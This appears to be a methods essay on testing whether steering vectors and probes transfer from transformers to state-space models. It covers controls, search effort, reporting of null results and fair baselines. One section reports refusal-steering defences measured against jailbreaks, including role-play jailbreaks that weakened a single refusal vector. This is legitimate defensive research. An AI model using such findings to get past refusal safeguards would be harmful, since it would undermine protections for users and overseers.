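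Success rates can depend heavily on the kind of intervention. In Mamba-2, one method succeeded in 114 of 335 trials and another in 333, with the same prompts, targets and locations in the model. In Nemotron 3.5, switching methods raised success from 130 of 621 trials to all 621. The two methods also changed the activations by different amounts, so part of the gain may come from the size of the change. A behaviour that responds almost every time may still respond when faulty code applies the vector at a fraction of its intended strength, so the team should also include a behaviour with a moderate effect.

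Zhang and Xin also checked their code by inserting the receiver's own activations back into it. The score stayed at exactly 8.8%, so the insertion did no damage, but code that inserted nothing would have given the same result. The random vectors rule out that possibility, because they cut the score to zero and so must have reached the model. Both checks are needed, since the random vectors alone would not show that the insertion itself was harmless.

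### Random directions of equal size

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes, whatever the vector's direction in almost all cases. Researchers therefore add random vectors of the same length to test whether an effect depends on the particular vector. This control matters for null results because researchers compare the new model with the transformer. If the transformer's effect comes mostly from disruption, its absence in a state-space model may only mean that the new model is harder to disrupt.

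Syed's mapped vectors had this problem. Six of the twelve reduced the number of answers with unwanted code, by between 13 and 46 out of 115, but in all six cases a random vector of equal length achieved at least half the reduction. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, the model refused 2% of harmless prompts without steering, and random directions carried through the map never raised this above 4% at any strength. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference, because a disrupted model may well stop inserting code but is unlikely to produce a polite refusal by accident. Counting sycophantic answers is closer to Syed's measure, since a confused answer usually isn't sycophantic either.

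One random vector isn't enough, because Gemma's own vector failed Syed's comparison with the default random seed but passed with three other seeds. When the team uses a map, it should create some of the random vectors in the source model and send them through the map, in case the map turns every direction towards one that affects the target.

Random vectors also need the same tuning as the real one. If the team picks the best layer and strength for the real vector but uses a fixed setting for the random ones, the selection alone gives the real vector an advantage. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this in a test on maths problems in 12 languages. Steering with a language's own vector gave an average accuracy of 65.9%. Random vectors, rescaled to the same length and chosen by the same procedure, gave 62.4%, slightly above the 62.1% for the most distant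 language's vector. Using the right vector rather than a random one therefore added about 3.4 points, which is the effect a new architecture would have to match.

### Whether the behaviour is strong enough to measure

Steering can't visibly reduce a behaviour that the target model hardly shows. Before using a model as a target for refusal, Armstrong and colleagues required it to refuse at least half of the harmful prompts without steering. Mistral-7B refused 9%, so they used it only as a source. Its own refusal direction was also weak, producing refusals on only 20% of harmless prompts.

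Zhang and Xin acknowledge that their experiment had no condition that clearly improved the receiver's answers. The receiver answered only 35 of the 396 questions correctly without help, and text from the sender didn't raise that number. We therefore can't tell whether the test could have shown a benefit. Their result is a good warning against blaming architecture, but it is weak evidence that models can't communicate through activations.

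A high baseline doesn't help if the target's own tool adds almost nothing to it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The success rate was 65.7% without steering, 68.0% with the target's own vectors and 71.0% with mapped ones, and the advantage of the mapped vectors wasn't significant. The mapped vectors' gain was 230% of the gain from the target's own vectors, but those added only 2.3 points, so there was very little to recover.

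The source needs the same check. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested whether probes for one language work on another, using 17 languages. Probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more, but weak probes could account for part of this pattern. In four languages, the probe was no better than chance even on its own language, so it had nothing to transfer. Probes were also generally less accurate in languages whose grammar differed more from the rest (r = −0.74).

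A study of architectures could go wrong in the same way if its state-space models are smaller or less thoroughly trained than its transformers. The probes built for the state-space models would then be weaker, and the drop in transfer would seem to be due to architecture. The researchers should publish the accuracy of each model's own probe next to the transfer results, and repeat the comparison using only models whose own probes work. They should still report the excluded models, because a probe that fails on the model it was built for is also evidence about the technique.

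## How much adaptation to attempt and how to report it

When a steering vector has no effect in a state-space model even though the controls worked, the team has to decide how much to adapt the method before giving up. It can rerun the method unchanged, retune its settings, or redesign it for the new architecture. The meaning of a null result depends on which of these the team tried.

### Unchanged, retuned or redesigned

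An unchanged rerun keeps the settings that worked in the transformer: the layer, the site (the exact point inside the layer), the strength of the vector, and the tokens at which the team adds it. Models differ in depth, so "the same layer" usually means the same relative depth. Some evidence supports this choice. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a 12-layer transformer and a 24-layer Mamba model, and found that a feature in layer 5 of the transformer typically had its closest match around layer 10 of Mamba. Strength is harder to carry over because activation sizes vary between models and sites.

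Retuning keeps the method and searches over these settings. A redesign changes what the method reads or alters. For example, Paulo and colleagues steered the recurrent state instead of the residual stream.

| Level | What the team changes | What a precise null shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | Only the software | The original settings don't work in this model | Other settings |
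| Retuning | Layer, strength, token position, site | Few or none of the settings in the searched range work | Settings outside the range, other designs |
| Redesign | What the method reads or alters | This design doesn't work in this model | Other designs |

How much adaptation a team should attempt depends on what it wants to claim. Rerunning the published recipe unchanged is enough to warn users that it fails on one model. A team that wants to advise others to drop the technique should at least retune it, because changing the strength, site or prompt format can turn a null result into a large effect. A team could also keep redesigning the technique indefinitely. A successful redesign supports the idea behind the technique but not the original recipe, so the team should report whether it reran, retuned or redesigned the technique.

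### Steering refusal in Mamba, RWKV and a hybrid

Bosco and Srinivasan ran into several nulls of this kind in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). They steered refusal in Falcon-Mamba (a state-space model), RWKV-6, the hybrid Zamba2 and two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When a probe flagged an incoming prompt as harmful, the code added this direction to the activations throughout the reply. They tested this defence on jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and used a judge model to count the harmful replies.

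The standard recipe estimates the refusal direction in the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan also estimated it at the write site, where a layer's output is before it joins the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba this is the output of the state-space block, and in the transformers they used the output of attention. They compared three combinations on 100 jailbreak prompts, keeping the vector length the same for all three within each model.

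| Where they estimated the direction | Where they added it | Jailbreak success, Falcon-Mamba | Jailbreak success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The 100% compliance rate overstates how often Falcon-Mamba helped, because the vector broke its text into repetition and the judge counted broken text as compliance. In a related test of residual-stream steering on the same model, only 9.5% of the replies to harmful prompts were coherent.

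On Falcon-Mamba, it made no difference whether the vector was added to a block's output or to the residual stream just afterwards, because each layer has a single block and the two sums are the same. The results did depend on where the direction was estimated. A team that had tried only the standard recipe on Falcon-Mamba could easily have blamed the state-space layers, but the direction estimated from the residual stream also did much worse in Mistral, a transformer.

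The comparison uses one vector length per model, and the residual-stream direction may need a different length. Bosco and Srinivasan measure strength as a multiple of the typical activation length at the site, and their main sweeps started at 0.25. At that strength, steering Falcon-Mamba's residual stream produced only broken text. Activations there are nearly eight times as long as at the block output, so the shortest vector in that sweep was about twice as long as one that worked at the block output.

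When they started at a strength of 0.02 instead, they found a narrow range of strengths that worked in Llama's residual stream. At 0.05, jailbreaks succeeded on 3 of 40 prompts, down from 11, and the text stayed coherent. At 0.1, more than a quarter of the replies were incoherent. The residual-stream direction helped less on Falcon-Mamba, where the best strength that kept the text coherent reduced successful jailbreaks from 40 of 40 to 33.

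In Zamba2's residual stream, a strength of 0.2 cut jailbreak success from 36.7% to 1.7%, but 0.3 raised it to 88.3%. The text was coherent at both strengths. A team that tried only one of them would have reported either a strong defence or a reversal.

How well a choice of layers works also depends on the strength. On Falcon3-Mamba, a second state-space model, Bosco and Srinivasan first chose layers by the rule that had worked on Falcon-Mamba. At a strength setting of 4, about a third of the replies were incoherent. At a setting of 1, the same layers stopped every jailbreak in the test and all the replies were coherent. A team that fixed the strength at 4 before comparing layers would have rejected those layers.

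The same problem with sites arises in Zamba2, a hybrid. In an early test, the refusal direction seemed to have only a weak effect, but the test covered only the attention outputs, and Zamba2 has attention in just 13 of its 81 layers. The effect at the Mamba layers was much larger, and Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the earlier weak result to their incomplete search. The best site also depends on the purpose. Steering as a defence was easier at the attention outputs, where it cut jailbreak success from 31.7% to zero. It also helped in an early group of Mamba layers but made things worse in a middle group.

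RWKV-6 has two write sites per layer, and at first neither seemed to respond because the early tests left out the model's chat format. With the right format, a refusal vector a quarter as long as the activations cut jailbreak success at one write site from 47.5% to 17.5%, while a random vector of the same length raised it to 82.5%. At the other site, the refusal vector lowered jailbreak success to 7.5% and a random vector lowered it to 15%, which are too close to tell apart with 40 prompts.

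In the corrected setup, Bosco and Srinivasan added vectors to RWKV-6's residual stream that were four times as long as its activations. Jailbreak success stayed at exactly 47.5% for both the refusal direction and a random one, and they conclude that the residual stream itself doesn't respond. But a random vector of that length should obscure most of what the stream carries and ruin the text, so the vector may never have reached the next layer. Comparing the next layer's input with and without the vector would show whether it did.

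Retuning can't help if the model lacks the behaviour. In Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but no steering strength made the model refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the model's light safety training, which left little refusal to strengthen. Steering did work in Zamba2, whose state-space layers are also Mamba-2, and this supports their explanation.

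On Falcon-Mamba, a single refusal vector was less effective against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so they also tried adding a second vector to suppress the role. In one setup, the refusal vector alone cut jailbreak success from 81.5% to 38%, and the two together cut it to 17.5%. This redesign didn't work on RWKV-6 or Zamba2, but neither failure is simple to interpret. On RWKV-6 the detector never fired, so every version produced identical text and the test provided no evidence about the vectors. When the researchers bypassed the detector, the two vectors together raised jailbreak success from 19% to 57%, which is evidence against this design. Zamba2 already resisted all of these jailbreaks without either vector, so the test couldn't have shown a benefit.

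Retuning also takes labelled prompts for the new model. A team with only a few may do better to map a detector from a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan made two detectors for Falcon-Mamba with the same small number of labelled prompts, one by mapping a direction from Llama and the other by building a direction from scratch. On a type of harm missing from those prompts, the mapped detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the other caught 62.8%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate.

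The study's main results come from only two state-space checkpoints and two transformers, and it includes only one RWKV-6 checkpoint. A smaller Zamba2 model responded much less, with jailbreak success falling only from 98.3% to 81.7%. At the fixed strength that Bosco and Srinivasan use for their main comparison of architectures, jailbreaks on RWKV-6 fell from 19 of 40 to 11 of 40. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the 95% interval for that drop runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points.

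The defence also has no practical advantage over a much simpler one. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced steering with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector, it blocked as many jailbreaks. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the model refused 47.5% with the fixed message and 46.3% with steering. The experiments are useful for learning where refusal vectors work in each architecture, but they don't give developers a reason to prefer steering.

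### Information that arrives one position late

A team can also get a null result by testing the wrong token. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, language models tend to predict B. Wang and colleagues wanted to find where a small Mamba model with 130 million parameters stores B in the meantime.

They used path patching, which replaces one internal value with its value from a slightly different text and lets the change spread only along chosen routes. Here the other text had a different token in place of B. They measured how far the model's logit for B (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) fell. Layer 17 mattered most, so they patched the input to its state-space memory at one position at a time.

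| What they patched in layer 17 | At B's own position | One position later |
|---|---|---|
| The values before the short convolution | Falls by 9 to 15 | Changes by less than 0.3 |
| The input to the state-space memory | Changes by 0.01 or less | Falls by 9 to 17 |

A fall of 9 divides the odds of B by about 8,000. An experimenter who patched the memory's input only at B's own position would have missed this effect completely, because the short convolution shifts the information by one position. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a second task, working out which of two people receives an object. They don't know why Mamba does this, and they didn't find a similar delay in transformers.

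The delay affects only some methods. Before the convolution, the information is still at B's own position, so methods that read or steer the residual stream there can still target that position. The patching result also shows only what information the model uses, not all the information present. Because the convolution also mixes in the current token, a probe on the memory's input at B's position might still detect B even though patching there has no effect.

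This delay appeared on two tasks in one small model, so it may not occur in every Mamba model. It is still a good reason to include the next position or two when searching inside a state-space layer. Testing three positions instead of one triples the work in that part of the search, but that is a much smaller problem than making a false claim about the architecture.

### How the best result grows with the search

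A team that has tried ten configurations, meaning ten combinations of settings, can't easily tell whether another ten would have changed its conclusion. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest plotting the best result a team can expect after trying n random configurations. Suppose the team has tried N configurations and recorded the result v of each. The estimate is

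E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the distinct results and P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N configurations that scored v or lower. The part in brackets is the chance that v is the best of n draws, since all n must score v or lower but they can't all score below it.

Suppose the sycophancy team tries five random configurations on each model. Steering cuts sycophantic answers by 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points in the transformer, and by 0, 1, 2, 5 and 13 points in the state-space model. With two draws, the chance that the state-space model's best result is 13 is 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. The chance that it is 5 is (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 28%. Multiplying each possible best result by its chance and adding the products gives an expected best result of 6.6 points.

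| Configurations tried | Expected best, transformer | Expected best, state-space model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 8.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 3 | 9.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 9.6 points | 10.1 points |

If the team stopped after one or two configurations, steering would usually look weaker in the state-space model. After five, the state-space model shows no sign of a disadvantage. Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover when they compared two text classifiers, trying 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to ten configurations, and a neural network did better beyond that.

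The formula assumes independent random draws, so it doesn't apply when a researcher adjusts settings by hand after seeing each result. It also can't predict what would happen beyond N. The curve has to flatten as it approaches the best result so far, so a flat end is weak evidence that the team has searched enough. A curve that is still climbing steeply is more informative, because it means the outcome depends on one or two rare configurations that a shorter search would probably have missed.

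### What a failed search rules out

If every configuration fails, the curve is flat and of little use, but the team can still calculate how many working configurations it might have missed. If a share p of the searched space works, n random draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures, up to about 14% of the searched space could still work. This limit is 45% after five failures, 5% after 60, and 1% after about 300.

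These figures assume that the team would recognise any working configuration it tried. If each test has only 80% power, the limit after 20 failures rises from 14% to 17%.

A working region can easily be smaller than 14% of the search space. Suppose steering works in only one layer out of 30 and only a tenth of the range of strengths. That is 1/300 of the space, and 20 random configurations have about a 6% chance of hitting it. The team would need about 900 for a 95% chance.

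How a team draws its settings matters as much as how many it draws. In Llama's residual stream, Bosco and Srinivasan found coherent defences at strengths of 0.02 and 0.05. If a team draws strengths evenly between 0.01 and 4, less than 1% of draws fall in the range from 0.02 to 0.05. Even if every other setting is right, 20 draws have a 14% chance of including at least one strength in that range. If the team draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling of strength the same chance, 15% of draws fall in that range and the chance rises to 96%.

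The formula gives no information about settings outside the search. If the team had started at 0.25, it would have learned nothing about 0.05, even from a thousand failures. The same is true of sites, token positions and designs it never tried.

Researchers can often search more efficiently than by random draws. Bosco and Srinivasan first use probes to find layers where harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate, then sweep the strength in those layers. The 14% formula doesn't apply to this search because the draws aren't random. The search also relies on probe accuracy to predict where steering will work, and it doesn't always do so. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe could detect harmfulness well from the step size, a quantity that controls how strongly each token updates the state. But replacing the step size with a constant left the model refusing about as often as before.

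### Fresh prompts for the winner

Picking the best of many configurations inflates its score, just as picking the best of many layers does. Suppose a team tests 20 steering configurations that have no effect, each on 100 new prompts, and about half of all answers are sycophantic. Each measured sycophancy rate has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the 20 is on average about 9 points below the true rate, so the team would seem to have found a 9-point effect.

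Choosing a configuration and reporting its score on the same prompts can produce a false difference between architectures in a transfer experiment. If the team tries 20 configurations on the transformer, reports the best score, and then tries only one configuration on the state-space model, it will on average see a 9-point gap even if steering does nothing in either model. To avoid this, the team has to score the chosen configuration on fresh prompts in both models.

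Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same bias in searches for better prompts. For each of 11 language models, they ran a random search at four budgets and kept a shortlist of prompts from each search. They used a set of maths questions to pick the best prompt on each list. Its score on those same questions was on average 3.06 points above their reference value. In just 21 of 44 cases, this score and the reference value agreed on whether tuning beat the default prompt.

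Reusing the questions probably explains only a small part of the 3.06 points. The reference is an average over the whole shortlist, with slightly more weight on better prompts, so a prompt that really is the best should beat it. When Zhang and colleagues chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, over repeated random splits, the result was still 2.25 points above the reference. The difference of about 0.8 points is a rough upper limit on the bias from reuse in this experiment. Steering experiments with 100 prompts per configuration can have a much larger bias, because each score is noisier.

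Fresh prompts remove the inflation from the winner's score, but they don't ensure that the best configuration won. Suppose one of the 20 configurations truly cuts sycophancy by 10 points and the other 19 do nothing. With a standard error of 5 points, the working one comes first only about 56% of the time. The rest of the time, the team tests a useless configuration on fresh prompts, gets a precise null and wrongly concludes that none of the 20 works. Taking the top four or five into a second round with more prompts makes this mistake less likely. The final test still needs prompts that neither round used.

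### A form for reporting the effort

Readers can apply these calculations only if the team publishes what it tried. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the ranges searched. In their checklist, they ask researchers to report both the number and the ranges, along with the search method, the rule for choosing the best configuration, the hardware and the running time.

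A null result on a new architecture needs a few more entries, because the team's skill and patience affect the outcome too. The sycophancy team might fill in the form like this:

| Entry | State-space model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Level of adaptation | Retuning | Unchanged published recipe |
| Sites searched | Block output, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Token positions | Last prompt token, every reply token | Every reply token |
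| Layers and strengths | All 48 layers, strengths from 0.01 to 4 on a logarithmic scale | One layer and one strength from the published recipe |
| Configurations tried | 60 random draws, plus 7 during debugging | 1, after an unknown number by earlier researchers |
| Prompts for tuning and for the final test | 200 and 1,000 | None and 1,000 |
| Compute | 6 GPU-hours | 1 GPU-hour |
| Person-hours | 50, including 30 on software | 4 |
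| Expertise | Two years with steering, none with state-space models | Two years with steering |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 60 draws, fixed in advance | Not applicable |

A team should report how many configurations it tried, including those it abandoned or used while debugging. If it reports only its last 20 attempts, the search looks smaller than it was, and readers can't judge how much of the best result may be due to luck. If the search fails, the team should also publish the result of every configuration, since the next team can use a group of weak effects at one site to decide where to look.

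Running sixty draws takes little compute, but writing code that reaches the right point in an unfamiliar layer can take many person-hours. In this example, the team spent most of its time on software, so a reader might suspect a software fault before suspecting the architecture.

Expertise is harder to quantify, but even a sentence describing it is useful. Someone who has worked with Mamba may know about the one-position delay or the chat format that a model needs, while a newcomer could spend 50 hours on searches that had no chance of working. Dodge and colleagues point out that past experience also narrows the ranges people search for familiar models, and that this effect is often impossible to measure. The form above lists a single configuration for the transformer but doesn't show the years of other people's tuning behind it, so equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison.

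Teams often keep adjusting the transformer until the method works, since they know it should, but give up on the new model when they run out of time or interest. A stopping rule fixed in advance, such as a limit of 60 configurations or 50 hours, prevents a team from stopping early because it expected a null result. If the team later goes past the limit, it can report the extra attempts separately.

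## Choosing a fair comparison when transformer methods have had years of refinement

The sycophancy team's form lists a single configuration for the transformer because other researchers had already found good settings for it. If steering looks weaker in the state-space model, the cause could be the architecture or the years of work that only the transformer has had. How much each contributes to the measured gap depends on which transformer result the team uses as its baseline.

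### Four baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Today's best transformer result | Is the safeguard as good in the new model now? | Mixes architecture with years of refinement |
| First published transformer recipe | Is the new architecture about where transformers were at the start? | Later researchers have hindsight |
| Both sides rebuilt with equal effort | Does architecture matter at this level of effort? | Expertise is hard to equalise |
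| Effect plotted against effort on both sides | Does the gap close as people work on it? | Costs the most |

Suppose the team tries 20 configurations on the state-space model, and the best one cuts sycophantic answers by 8 points on fresh prompts, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 9.5. In a matched transformer, the best current method cuts them by 22 points, the first published recipe by 9, and the best of 20 configurations by 12. For simplicity, we treat the transformer effects as exact. As before, the technique counts as transferring if the new model keeps at least half of the transformer's effect, and effects below 5 points don't matter in practice.

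| Baseline | Transformer effect | Half of it | Recovery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best | 22 points | 11 points | 36% | Transfers partly, keeps less than half |
| First published recipe | 9 points | 4.5 points | 89% | Transfers |
| Equal effort | 12 points | 6 points | 67% | Transfers |

The state-space result is the same in every row, so a team could claim that steering loses most of its strength outside transformers if it reported only the first row, or almost none if it reported only the second.

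The comparison with the first recipe favors the state-space model, because the state-space model's 8 points came from 20 attempts and the transformer's 9 came from one. The team also knows things that nobody knew when that recipe was new. It should at least run the first recipe on its current transformer and prompts, since the published number comes from an older model and a different test.

Plotting effect against effort shows how much the equal-effort verdict depends on the amount of effort. Here both searches start from the first published recipe:

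| Configurations tried on each model | Transformer | State-space model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points | 1 point | 11% |
| 5 | 11 points | 4 points | 36% |
| 20 | 12 points | 8 points | 67% |
| 60 | 12 points | 11 points | 92% |

A team that tested five configurations would conclude that the state-space model keeps less than half of the effect, but if it tested 60, it would find almost no difference.

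### How much refinement can be worth

A well-documented example comes from language modelling before transformers, when the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997. Researchers scored models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) lists results on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus. An LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 78.4 in 2014, and the paper's own LSTM of the same size scored 58.3 three years later. The recurrent cell was essentially the same, but the regularisation, embeddings and tuning had changed.

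By then newer designs had overtaken the LSTM in published comparisons. Melis and colleagues gave the LSTM and two of its rivals the same automatic tuning:

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After the same tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

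The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more. They call this extra tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reports that an ordinary LSTM beat more complicated designs by about 1 point on the same corpus.

Uneven refinement can make one architecture look better than another. Alignment research has mostly focused on transformers, the older design, so the bias probably favours them. But perplexity, unlike steering strength, measures what training directly optimises, so the LSTM's recovery in perplexity is no evidence that steering in state-space models will catch up.

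Steering vectors have a much shorter history. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) computed a vector from a single pair of prompts and tried it mainly on GPT-2 XL. Four months later, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli et al., 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs and steered seven behaviours. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) controlled refusal in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, choosing the layer and token position separately for each model. By 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan were steering only when a detector fired and estimating the direction at the write site instead of in the residual stream.

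These papers use different models, behaviours and measures, so their results don't show a single trend of improvement. Their dates still matter for choosing a baseline. Paulo and colleagues published their Mamba experiments in April 2024, four months after the Llama 2 steering paper, so they compared the two architectures when steering was new on both. Comparing their Mamba results with the best transformer method of 2026 would give transformers two extra years of refinement.

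### One recipe for every architecture

Using identical settings for both architectures seems fair and takes little effort. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) deliberately did this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, when they tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

Narang and colleagues tested whether the fixed settings had caused the poor results by tuning one of the failures, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss had been 2.40, against 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. Of 25 more configurations, only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. The successful settings also cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which gave up most of what makes the design distinctive. The researchers argue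 that a useful change shouldn't need much tuning.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes, again without tuning them individually. At 1.2 billion parameters, two of the changes produced a statistically significant improvement in average accuracy after correction for the number of tests. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds.

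The title is stronger than the data. Zhao and colleagues tested seven promising changes in full training runs at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although only one had passed the corrected test at the smaller size. They ran the baseline only once at 3 billion, so an unlucky seed could have inflated all seven gains. Even so, missing significance at one size doesn't show that a change has no benefit. Under the shared recipe, attention residuals, Moonshot's replacement for the plain residual sum, also scored 6.1 points below the baseline at the smaller size, while Moonshot reports benefits in a much larger model.

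Both studies are good evidence that an improvement often disappears when people move it to a new setting without tuning. But they tested changes to models, while people apply steering to finished models, so we can't use the studies' failure rates to estimate how often steering will carry over.

In image recognition, a newer training recipe made an older architecture more accurate. Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but they also came with new training methods. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained an older convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a recipe close to the transformers' own, including a newer optimizer, heavier data augmentation and 300 passes through the data instead of 90. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the network. They then redesigned the network step by step, often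 borrowing from transformers, and reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for the comparable transformer. The recipe accounts for a little under half of the total rise.

A team that sees a gap like this one in steering shouldn't assume that retuning will close it. More than half of this gap could be closed only by changing the architecture. A team testing a finished state-space model can't do that, so it can only redesign the method.

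ConvNeXt, the network from this work, later had the opposite problem. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) describes training many networks with one modern recipe that usually works well on old and new designs. Only ConvNeXt did substantially worse, so the researchers went back to its original recipe. If they had kept the settings identical, they would have underestimated it.

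Settings can fail to carry over even when the architecture stays the same. When Melis and colleagues trained an LSTM on a second corpus with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning on the new corpus brought it down to 65.9.

### Making the effort equal

Equal effort usually means trying the same number of configurations for each method, but that can favour the method with fewer settings. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Adam, one of these optimizers, has several settings, but most people tune only the learning rate. With budgets of up to 16 configurations, tuning the learning rate alone gave better average results on the classification tasks than tuning every setting. With larger budgets, tuning every setting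 did better on some tasks.

Variants of an older optimizer, SGD, were about 20% worse than Adam at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones. A bigger budget also changed some rankings, but Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to be best at every budget.

Steering a state-space model involves more choices than steering a transformer, because the team can also intervene on the recurrent state. If the team tries 20 configurations on each model, it tests a smaller fraction of the options for the state-space model. This could explain the effort curve in the example.

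Knowing where to search for good settings is also part of a method. Teja S and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings. They estimated most of these distributions by searching wide ranges on every task, keeping the settings that came within 20% of the best result and fitting a distribution to them. A steering team could do the same with several small models of each architecture before the main test. The search ranges for both architectures would then come from the same procedure, which would remove some of the transformer's inherited advantage. The team should include this step in its tuning budget, which the optimizer study did not do.

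The team also has to measure the effort it actually spends. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe how their own comparison went wrong. They had built Orcetra, a program that automatically chooses and tunes machine-learning models, and it beat two established rivals on 57.1% of 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. But Orcetra checked the time only between trials and took a median of 120 seconds, while its rivals took 62 and 70. It also used the test data to pick its best model. After Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and gave each program an equal share of the machine, Orcetra's win rate on the datasets they reran fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 percentage points of the fall to using the test data to pick models and most of the rest to unequal computing time.

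In a steering experiment, the overrun is more likely to be in person-hours. If a team tries 20 configurations on each model but spends an extra week finding out why the transformer's results look odd, it has put more effort into the transformer, and only a record like the effort form described earlier would show this.

### Prompts, measures and software

A test developed on transformers can favor them even when a team tunes both models equally. Suppose steering lowers sycophancy by 10 points on average in both a transformer and a state-space model across 1,000 candidate prompts. In each model, the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between the two models' effects is 0.5. If the test's developers kept the 300 prompts on which steering worked best in the transformer, the average effect on those would be about 22 points in the transformer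 and 16 in the state-space model, a 6-point gap created by the selection alone. To avoid this, the team can choose prompts without looking at either model's steering results, or select half of them using each model's results.

A measure that works well on ordinary transformers can also mislead on altered ones. Researchers often use loss as a substitute for accuracy on real tasks because it is easier to measure. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the standard attention formula with a sigmoid function raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Someone looking only at loss would have judged the two models almost equal. A team that scores sycophancy by the probability of one answer letter should check, in both architectures, that this score agrees with the models' longer written answers.

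Software can limit what a team can test. In the same study, Zhao and colleagues tested only a partial version of hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, because the shared codebase couldn't support the full version. The partial version scored 2 points below the baseline. In the earlier study by Narang and colleagues, several of the successful changes had been developed in the codebase the study used. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct, so outright errors probably don't explain the pattern.

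### What a matched pair leaves unmatched

A matched pair of models rules out large differences in training data and size, but it usually leaves other differences, as the Mamba and BTLM pair does.

Mamba models are usually deeper than transformers. This may matter little for general ability. When Narang and colleagues varied a transformer's depth from 6 to 24 layers in its encoder and decoder while keeping the parameter count constant, the final loss stayed between 1.83 and 1.86. Depth may matter much more for what researchers can read from a model's activations.

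Embeddings can also make a comparison unfair, because some models share one matrix between input and output and others use two. In the experiments by Melis and colleagues, switching from one matrix to two raised the LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2 and the highway network's from 62.2 to 64.6. The LSTM led by 3.9 points when both models shared the matrix and by only 1.4 when neither did. If only the highway network had shared it, the LSTM would have been 1 point behind. Narang and colleagues found that using separate matrices helped slightly in their much larger transformers, so a team can't correct for this difference by subtracting a standard amount.

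The comparison also depends on post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Fine-tuning both models on the same conversations with the same settings matches the procedure but may not match the outcome, as happened with ConvNeXt. If the transformer ends up giving sycophantic answers 60% of the time and the state-space model 35%, steering has less sycophancy to remove in the state-space model. The team could tune each model's post-training until the two rates agree, but then the procedures would differ, so it can't always match both.

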